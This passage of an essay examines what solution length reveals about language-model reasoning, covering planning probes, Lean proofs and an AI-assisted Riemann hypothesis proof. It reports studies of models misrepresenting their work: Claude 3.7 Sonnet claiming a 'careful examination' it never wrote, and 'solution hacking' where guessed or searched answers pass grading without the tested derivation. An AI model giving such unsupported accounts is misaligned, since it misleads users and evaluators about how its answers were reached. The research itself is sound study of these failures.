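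The harder training set had solutions of up to 21 operations, and the model solved many problems that required up to 32. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary operations. The researchers then asked about a different quantity in the same problems, which changed what the answer depended on and made the problems unlike those in training. Even then, correct solutions contained at most 0.66 unnecessary operations on average.

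Recall can't explain this. The harder problems have at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, even ignoring numbers and wording, and Ye and colleagues kept the test patterns out of the training data.

Economy is evidence of reasoning here because it would be very unlikely without it. Imagine a solution with ten points at which the solver could calculate either something the answer needs or something it doesn't. A solver that chose at random would avoid every useless step only once in 1,024 attempts, while one that had identified the needed quantities would nearly always avoid them. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1,000. (The ten choices are invented, but the real problems do offer many such choices.)

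The training solutions contained only necessary steps, so the model had learned to be brief. But the necessary steps differ from problem to problem, so the model still had to work out which ones each new problem required. A model trained on long traces with unnecessary steps might be just as good at identifying the needed quantities and still calculate the others, so a roundabout solution doesn't show that a model lacks this ability.

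Ye and colleagues also used probes to look for the plan in the model's activations. After the model had read the question but before it had written anything, a probe predicted whether the answer depended on a given quantity, with 94.7% to 99.8% accuracy on problems of the usual kind.

In one test on the longest problems with a changed question, the model's correct solutions included 1,566 needless quantities. The probe had wrongly marked 1,196 of them (76%) as necessary, so in this model a detour often came from a mistake in the plan. This suggests that the model used the information the probe detected, though Ye and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the solutions changed.

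Before the model reached the question, its activations already showed which quantities depended on which, including many that turned out not to matter. A model can therefore do unnecessary work internally and still write the shortest possible solution.

### How far ahead larger models plan

A model can also improvise text that looks planned. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model could write most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could settle on "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The paper counts a case as planning only if a representation of the later word is active early and influences the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, with both "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates.

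Models don't seem to plan ahead all the time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on three models to predict later tokens in ordinary text. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they were no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs of the final answer in the activations of models writing reasoning traces. One of their twelve tasks was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe was right about half the time, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, the early activations contained a rough indication of the answer.

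This doesn't contradict the results from the small model, because a model can identify which quantities to calculate before calculating their values.

Xu and colleagues' results also show that a short trace doesn't necessarily mean the model already knew the answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on their tasks. Its traces were about a tenth as long as those of the larger Qwen3 models, and it outperformed them on the three tasks that most clearly require step-by-step work. Yet on the counting task its answer still appeared only at the end, so the model still depended on what it wrote.

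Models also seem limited in how far ahead they can plan without writing out the steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) had models find paths through networks of connected points, and gave them only the correct answers to learn from, not the steps. Tiny transformers learned to plan up to three steps ahead internally, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B up to five. GPT-5.4, which had only seen examples in its prompt, managed seven. The small model's 32-operation problems are not directly comparable, because it had seen full solutions in training and many of the operations did not depend on each other. But if a short answer would have taken twenty dependent steps to plan, the model more likely memorized it, took a shortcut, or worked it out in a trace the reader hasn't seen.

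Models that write at length may also be planning, at least in the sense of setting the length in advance. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a probe could predict the length of a model's reasoning trace before its first token, with a correlation of over 0.8. The probe may only be detecting the model's estimate of the question's difficulty. Either way, the length is predictable before the model has run into any difficulties.

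### A leap from one case to all

A problem from the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, asks for all positive whole numbers n for which

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. For n = 1, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3 work, because 6 + 6 = 12. No other n works, and the proof is short.

Suppose there is a solution with n at least 3. The terms 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, so 3bⁿ must be even. This makes b even and 3bⁿ divisible by 8. Then 2aⁿ must be divisible by 4, so a is even. That makes 4cⁿ divisible by 8, so c is even. Halving a, b and c therefore gives a smaller solution, which can be halved in the same way. Positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, so no solution exists. For n = 2, a similar argument works with division by 3.

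Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, also answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fail. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. Its answer contained no such examination, and there was no separate thinking trace that could have contained one.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found leaps of this kind in 13 of the model's 69 correct answers to Putnam problems (18.8%). They had left out questions with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no. They used another language model to flag suspicious steps, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand.

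The researchers found the same behaviour on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, so the models were probably not remembering the answers and making up the working. Of the 17 answers flagged there, 14 did contain an illogical leap. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own step in a new chat, it classified the step as obviously invalid.

When the researchers repeated the questions that had produced a leap, 65% of the new answers also contained one, so the leaps were not random slips either. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of a short answer to the kind of problem on which a model is known to take shortcuts.

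Arcuschin and colleagues compared three pairs of models, each a conventional model and a reasoning model from the same developer. In all three pairs, the reasoning model's correct answers contained fewer leaps. Longer traces did go with better-supported answers here, but reasoning models differ from conventional ones in more than trace length.

### How common shortcuts are on hard problems

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied a wider range of shortcuts, which they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it uses a shortcut that experts would not accept instead of the ability the problem is meant to test. The shortcut may find the answer, or confirm that it fits, without validly deriving it. Their examples include guessing a formula from memory, generalizing from a few cases, and searching numerically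 for something the solver should derive.

One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, so the primes had to be close to that. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

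This is a doubtful example of a shortcut. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so if six consecutive primes multiply to the given number, they must be the answer, and the model's final multiplication shows that they do. A shortcut, as defined here, leaves the answer unproven, so this is a valid solution, though it doesn't demonstrate the skill the problem's author had in mind.

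Clearer cases come from other subjects. When asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, a model got stuck, wrote that it would "recall known fact", and gave the remembered answer, a parabola, with two lines of justification. In another solution, a model asked for the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038. Recalling a theorem is legitimate if the problem lets the solver rely on it, but in these solutions the remembered result was what the model was supposed to derive.

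A panel of language models judged how often this happened, with no model voting on its own solutions. Of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Part of the rise comes from weaker models, which the researchers left out of the easy set. With only the strongest model of each family, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

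Difficulty isn't the only cause, since the panel flagged only about 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest a whole number is easier to guess and check than the symbolic formulas such problems ask for.

The share of correct answers that came from hacks is more useful to anyone who relies on those answers. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models on the competition and expert-level problems. The last column of the table counts only correct answers that were not flagged.

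| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini come out ahead once the flagged ones no longer count.

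These figures depend on how good the panel was. Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions without seeing the automatic verdicts. The panel caught 61.2% of the hacks the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. It was therefore about 3.6 times as likely to flag a hack as a clean solution, which makes a flag useful evidence but far from conclusive.

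The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the 300 solutions, but this isn't an estimate of how common hacking is. To give the experts enough examples, the researchers chose many solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged.

Ren and colleagues describe the panel's figures as lower bounds, because it missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. That balance depends on the sample. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. A separate calculation, based on the earlier judge, is more persuasive because it corrects for the way they chose the sample:

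estimated share of hacks = (share of flags that experts confirmed × share flagged) + (share of unflagged solutions that were hacks × share not flagged)

In physics, the earlier judge flagged about 13% of the solutions by the three strongest models. Experts confirmed 54% of its flags and found hacks in 17% of the solutions it had passed. The estimated share of solutions with hacks is therefore 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. The estimates for mathematics and chemistry also rose.

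Checking each step for errors isn't enough to detect shortcuts. A solver asked to derive a root of an equation can instead find it by repeatedly halving an interval, without making an error. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on correct answers, only about 42% of the answers it flagged were hacks.

Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to take shortcuts and let them decline to answer, which helps show whether the models could have solved these problems properly. Under the strictest instruction, the panel flagged 6.9% of solutions, down from 22.3%, but the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, when it should have risen if the models had often had a valid derivation available. On competition mathematics, a milder instruction raised this share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so on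 more manageable problems a model that takes a shortcut can sometimes also find a valid solution.

### Right outputs from unintended rules

A shortcut can also be more complicated than the inference it replaces. Evidence for this comes from ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

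In one puzzle, the rule is to output the colour in the middle. The models received each grid with its colours written as numbers from 0 to 9. OpenAI's o3 gave the intended rule, to return the middle element of the list. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and gives the correct output for the test grid.

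Claude's rule gives the right answer for the row 3, 5, 9 because each number occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. For the row 5, 3, 9, the rule still gives 5, but the middle colour is 3. Claude's rule has more steps than the intended one but ignores the colours' positions, which are what the puzzle is about.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule as well as the output, and compared the rules with ones people had written in an earlier study. When the grids were given as numbers, o3 got about 76% of the outputs right, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lower for Claude Sonnet 4 (19%) and people (7%).

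The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct outputs. If all of these were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the order of the number codes. A model may not have used the rule it wrote down, although the output followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

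When the models received pictures instead of numbers, the mismatch reversed. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct output on only 29.2%. Judging a model's reasoning by output accuracy alone can therefore underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

A model that uses an unintended rule has a good chance of getting a single test grid right by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

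If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed on every grid, these two figures would be the same. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The result lies between these extremes. Some failures may come from unintended rules that worked on only some grids, but others may be slips in applying the right rule, since one wrong cell made the whole output count as wrong. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' activations grouped the puzzles by operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the specific rules differed. So the models represent something more general than the details of each grid.

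### Length and validity

"Shortcut" here refers to what a solution fails to establish, regardless of its length. Even a search through millions of cases can be a shortcut.

For the earlier equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, a model could test all values of a, b and c up to 100 for every n from 2 to 10, instead of trying one case. All nine million cases fail. The model's calculations and its conclusion that only n = 1 works would be correct, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow, because infinitely many cases remain untested. A pattern can hold in many cases and still fail in others. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but equals 41 × 41 when n = 40.

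| Solution | Length | Is the answer established? |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' model finds X and Y and skips E | Short | Yes, each step follows from the problem |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries one case for n = 2 and rules out every larger n | Short | No, one failure says nothing about the other cases |
| A model tests numbers near 200,162 and finds six primes with the right product | Long | Yes, because a number has only one prime factorization |
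| A search tries nine million cases of the equation and rules out all the rest (invented) | Long | No, infinitely many cases remain |

Searching is a valid method, not a hack, when it is exhaustive. If a puzzle has 2,520 possible arrangements and a solver checks them all, the result is a proof, however tedious. Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack therefore excludes a search that covers all the cases and shows that it does. Their judges didn't always apply this distinction correctly. The earlier judge sometimes flagged complete case analyses as brute force, so some of the solutions it counted as hacks were probably valid.

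A solver doesn't always have to check every possibility, either. If the task is to find one example, the solver can stop at the first one. To find all solutions, or the largest, it has to show that no unchecked possibility could change the answer. This might take one line, such as a proof that any solution must be smaller than 100.

An exhaustive search therefore counts as genuine reasoning here, as brute force did on the brainteasers. An examiner testing number theory still has good reason to give the six-primes solution no credit, but it is good enough for someone who only needs the factors.

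A few more steps can sometimes turn a shortcut into a much better argument. In one of Ren and colleagues' chemistry problems, a model had to identify a thallium salt from the fact that 81% of its mass was metal. The model tried thallium sulphate, calculated that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for two obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Those calculations would not have changed the answer, and a reader who already knew it might have taken them for a detour.

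## Needlessly long proofs of problems nobody had solved

A model that helps settle an open problem can't have copied a complete solution from its training data. Some of the resulting proofs are also far longer than necessary, so they are useful for examining what length adds to the evidence of reasoning once such copying is ruled out.

The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

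Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that independently written checkers also accepted the full proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes when exported.

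### How long the proof was

Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he admitted this number was a "joke". He had made the text long on purpose because he found big numbers funny. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but readers can't check either figure because Alpöge released only the code.

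People have compared these numbers with a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a Stanford postdoc. He worked without AI, and his draft appeared the same day. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many number theorists are withholding judgement on it, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Until someone confirms that Masullo's proof works, it isn't a known shorter solution and can't show that Alpöge's is roundabout.

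On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof in two editions, which made a usable comparison possible. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the compact edition and confirmed that it proves the same five theorems as the original. The line counts in the table come from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, except those for the compact edition, which come from Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

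| Version | Lines |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after trimming by Lean users, 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 477,927 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 113,000 |

The last two counts include comments and blank lines. Without them, the readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000. Counting every line, the original is about 155 times as long as the compact edition, so it is roundabout in the sense used here.

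However, very little of the proof was a detour that could simply be cut. According to Jay, volunteers used automated tools to find code that the final theorems never used. Deleting all of it would have removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Further trimming brought the total cut to about a fifth. Most of the remaining code did contribute to the result, but a rewrite could do the same work in far fewer lines, much as a formula can replace adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one.

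The 8% also indicates that the extra millions of lines are not mainly left over from failed approaches. If Claude had tried many approaches and left the failures in the code, they would show up as code that the final theorems don't use, and there was little of that.

The readable edition has been much harder to shorten. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version of the proof, found on 27 November that contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition. It still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and lemmas that the main theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks that small edits can't shorten it much further and that a much shorter proof would need a new idea.

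### How much of it was Alpöge's own

The joke explains the large page count Alpöge announced, but not the 17 million lines of code. He said he expected most of it to be unnecessary, and the rewrite two days later showed he was right about the code.

The proof is long partly because Lean's Mathlib library lacked much of the mathematics needed for it. Jay reports that the final argument requires only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A mathematician writing for colleagues would cite a published theorem in one line, but Alpöge and Claude had to prove it. Comparing the code with a journal article would therefore make the proof look more roundabout than it is. The rewrite is a fairer comparison because it also relies only on Mathlib and has to build the same kind of foundations.

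*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and repeatedly guided it with expert knowledge, which makes it harder to say who chose the route. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

In the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The main steps took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge also suspected that he himself had built some strange and inefficient choices into the argument.

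An unnecessary step in this proof could therefore have come from either of them, so the route isn't reliable evidence of how Claude reasons alone.

### What novelty rules out

There is a strong argument that somebody reasoned to produce this proof. The theorem was open, the proof is valid, and its conclusion depends on intermediate results that no earlier source had combined in this way. Copying a finished proof would almost certainly not have produced it, so by the likelihood ratios discussed earlier, the correct proof is overwhelming evidence against such copying.

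This argument doesn't depend on the proof's length. A ten-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have been impossible to copy, and mathematicians would probably have found it more impressive. Someone who already knows that the theorem was open and the proof is correct learns nothing more from its 17 million lines about whether it was copied.

A model can also produce a new proof by recalling techniques from many published papers and combining them in a way that nobody has tried. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into fourteen components, making it easier to tell what is new.

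The guide describes the proof in three stages. Alpöge and Claude first show that certain sums over the prime numbers stay below a limit throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. They then show that a zero to the right of the line in the hypothesis would make the sums exceed this limit. Finally, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the left. The last two stages use well-understood methods, so the hard part is establishing the limit. The proof does this with tools from established areas of number theory, such as Galois representations and theta lifts (a way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another). Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

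Claude's earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis is also consistent with this. Someone had asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis, and it found a smaller new result about the zeta function. Anthropic described the result in August 2026 and presented it as a case of AI taking mathematicians' existing ideas further.

But combining known techniques can require a great deal of reasoning. In Alpöge's account, for example, an older proof of a related theorem relies on multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, which would mean about a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million.

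Theta lifts were in the literature, but the length of the chain had to suit this problem. If Claude worked out that length as Alpöge describes, it produced the kind of intermediate result that genuine reasoning requires. Kambhampati could still call this approximate retrieval, but human mathematicians also find new proofs by fitting known techniques to new problems.

The argument from novelty is weakest for the longest part of the proof. Only 6.6% of the code is the final argument, and much of the rest establishes theories that textbooks and papers already explain, so the proof's length mostly reflects known mathematics. Claude could have recalled many of those explanations, but it could not have copied Lean code for theories that nobody had formalized. Published proofs also usually skip steps that Lean requires, and writing them out takes some work.

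### Measuring needless steps

A single proof can't show whether AI-written proofs are generally longer than necessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib. It measured proof terms, the complete logical records that Lean produces from the code and then checks.

A small example helps to explain what the measurements mean. Suppose we want to prove that if a, b, c and d are odd, then a² + b² + c² + d² is not divisible by 8. We can show in five steps that a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8:

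1. Because a is odd, a = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Squaring this gives a² = 4k² + 4k + 1.
3. We can rewrite this as a² = 4k(k + 1) + 1.
4. One of k and k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 8.
5. Therefore a² leaves a remainder of 1.

Doing the same for b, c and d brings the total to 20 steps. One more step adds the four remainders to get 4, which completes the proof in 21 steps.

The proof is shorter if we prove only once that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1. If stating this claim and each use of it take one step each, the proof takes 1 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 11 steps. This saves ten steps because the proof uses the claim four times.

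If the theorem were only about a² + 1, the same claim would lengthen the proof from 5 + 1 = 6 steps to 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 8. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

Aryal also asked how much of the possible saving the proofs achieve. In the example with four numbers, the most we can save is ten steps. Someone who uses the claim for a, b and c but works out d from the beginning needs 1 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 15 steps. That saves six of the possible ten, or 60%. (Counting steps like this simplifies Aryal's method, which uses the size of the proof terms.)

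| Measurement | OpenAI's proofs | mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs made larger by their intermediate claims | 40% | 13% |
| Share of the possible saving achieved | 31% | 73% |
| The same, for proofs without automated tactics | 55% | 86% |

Automated tactics are commands that tell Lean to find part of a proof by itself. A single word such as "simp" can produce a very long proof term. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more of these commands. Most of the extra length therefore comes from Lean's own programs and is not evidence of how the language model reasoned.

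The gap in the last row is more interesting because it remains when Lean's automation is excluded. OpenAI's proofs then start with no more avoidable repetition than mathlib's, but remove less of it. The model may not have detected that two parts of the proof were the same, which would resemble the brute-force solutions to the brainteasers. Or it may have detected the repetition and left it in, since Lean accepts a repetitive proof as readily as a neat one.

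Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, approaches the same problem through software, where programmers replace repeated code with a named routine. Letovsky suggests that an AI can make a proof longer and harder to understand by repeating itself instead of introducing definitions. This might also explain how the Riemann proof could shrink so much when so little of it was unused, although nobody has measured how much of the reduction came from removing repetition.

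An intermediate claim that saves no steps can still divide a hard problem into manageable parts or help a reader follow the argument. Some of the claims in OpenAI's proofs may be left over from how the model broke the problem down, which would make them weak evidence of planning. But a model that had simply learned to write proofs in this style would include the same claims.

Mathlib is also a demanding standard, because its contributors write general results for other people to reuse, whereas a research project only has to prove its theorem. In another comparison, the mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of the library. After Aryal set aside the output of automated tactics, it was still 3.4 to 3.9 times as far. This shows that the proofs are unusual, but Aryal warns that the two collections cover different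 subjects, which could affect this comparison.

### Shortening proofs by other authors

If human proofs contain just as much unnecessary material, we learn little about AI by finding it in an AI's proof. The Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition to shorten existing proofs, looks like a natural way to compare the two. It used 60 theorems from six sources, and entrants had to make the theorems' proofs shorter and quicker to check without changing what they prove.

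Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, had an OpenAI model propose shorter versions and used Lean to test each one, spending at most three dollars per theorem. The new proofs were 80% shorter on average, and their total length fell from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. The computation needed to check them fell by 83%, so the model hadn't merely replaced written steps with computationally heavy automation.

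The proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, shrank by 96%, and those from PhysLib, a physics library, by 69%. Three of the ten PhysLib proofs were only 4 to 12 tokens long, which left little to remove. These results compare sources rather than human and AI authors. Rao and colleagues say that agents increasingly write such proofs, so we can't assume that all the originals are human work. The competition shows that working proofs from many sources can be much shorter, but not whether AI-written proofs can be shortened more than human ones. Testing that would require putting the same effort into shortening human and AI proofs of the same theorems.

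Any figure for a proof's unnecessary length depends on the best alternative found so far, and therefore depends heavily on how much effort has gone into finding one. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring*, entered the same competition with a smaller, freely available model and cut the proofs by 62%. Rao and colleagues' result rose from 75% to 80% over four runs as they improved their system and were able to test more candidates. The original proofs hadn't changed, but more of their length appeared unnecessary after the last run than after the first.

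The entries also show that a short proof can take a lot of search to find. Rao and colleagues' system tested 13,429 candidates for 60 theorems, or about 224 each, and 38% of the candidates failed. Zhang and colleagues' system recorded 53,972 candidates, about 900 per theorem, of which only 15,032 were valid. None of these attempts appears in the final proofs. We know that the short replacements took hundreds of attempts each on average, but a reader who treated length as a sign of search would conclude that the long originals took more.

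### The finished proof and the work behind it

A finished Lean proof, even a long one, is a poor record of how someone found it. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) point out in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* that it shows little about which subproblems an AI system tried or why. To study the process itself, they replayed the history of nine human collaborations in Lean. At each of more than 6,000 points, they gave three AI agents the unfinished project, asked them to take the next step, and compared the result with what the people had done.

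People removed 4,913 definitions, which in this study include lemmas and theorems, while the agents built on Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 removed 618, 408 and 57 respectively. Between 59% and 92% of the agents' modifications were at places marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, compared with 19% of people's.

A project that grows in this way will tend to keep material that a person would throw out or merge. The extra length would then come from a habit of adding without tidying up, much like the tendency toward length that models acquire in training. But the agents had only a vague instruction, which didn't ask them to tidy anything. They also ran on older models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), and Gyevnár and DeDeo measured single steps rather than complete proofs. Claude's part in shortening the Riemann proof shows that a newer model can help remove a great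 deal when that is the task.

Finding out how a model reached a proof requires a record of the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, for example, gives a timeline of the eleven days Claude took to write the proof in Lean, with word-for-word excerpts from its reasoning. A complete record would show whether Claude tried an approach and dropped it, which the finished code can't. But Anthropic selected the excerpts, and mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Claude could have known the route from the start.

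The unit distance problem was open until an OpenAI model solved it in May 2026, so in that respect it is a better case. But OpenAI published only the edited summary of the model's reasoning, so readers can't count the dead ends or check whether a later step depended on an earlier one.

Without a record, researchers can still test the model on a changed problem. Alpöge's proof covers a family of functions related to the zeta function, and he said in his announcement that he expected the method to extend to a larger family with more time. Someone could ask Claude to make that extension without guidance. Claude would have access to the published proof, so success would not show that it could have found the original argument. But it would have to work out which steps still hold and replace the rest, and Lean could check the new proof whatever its length.
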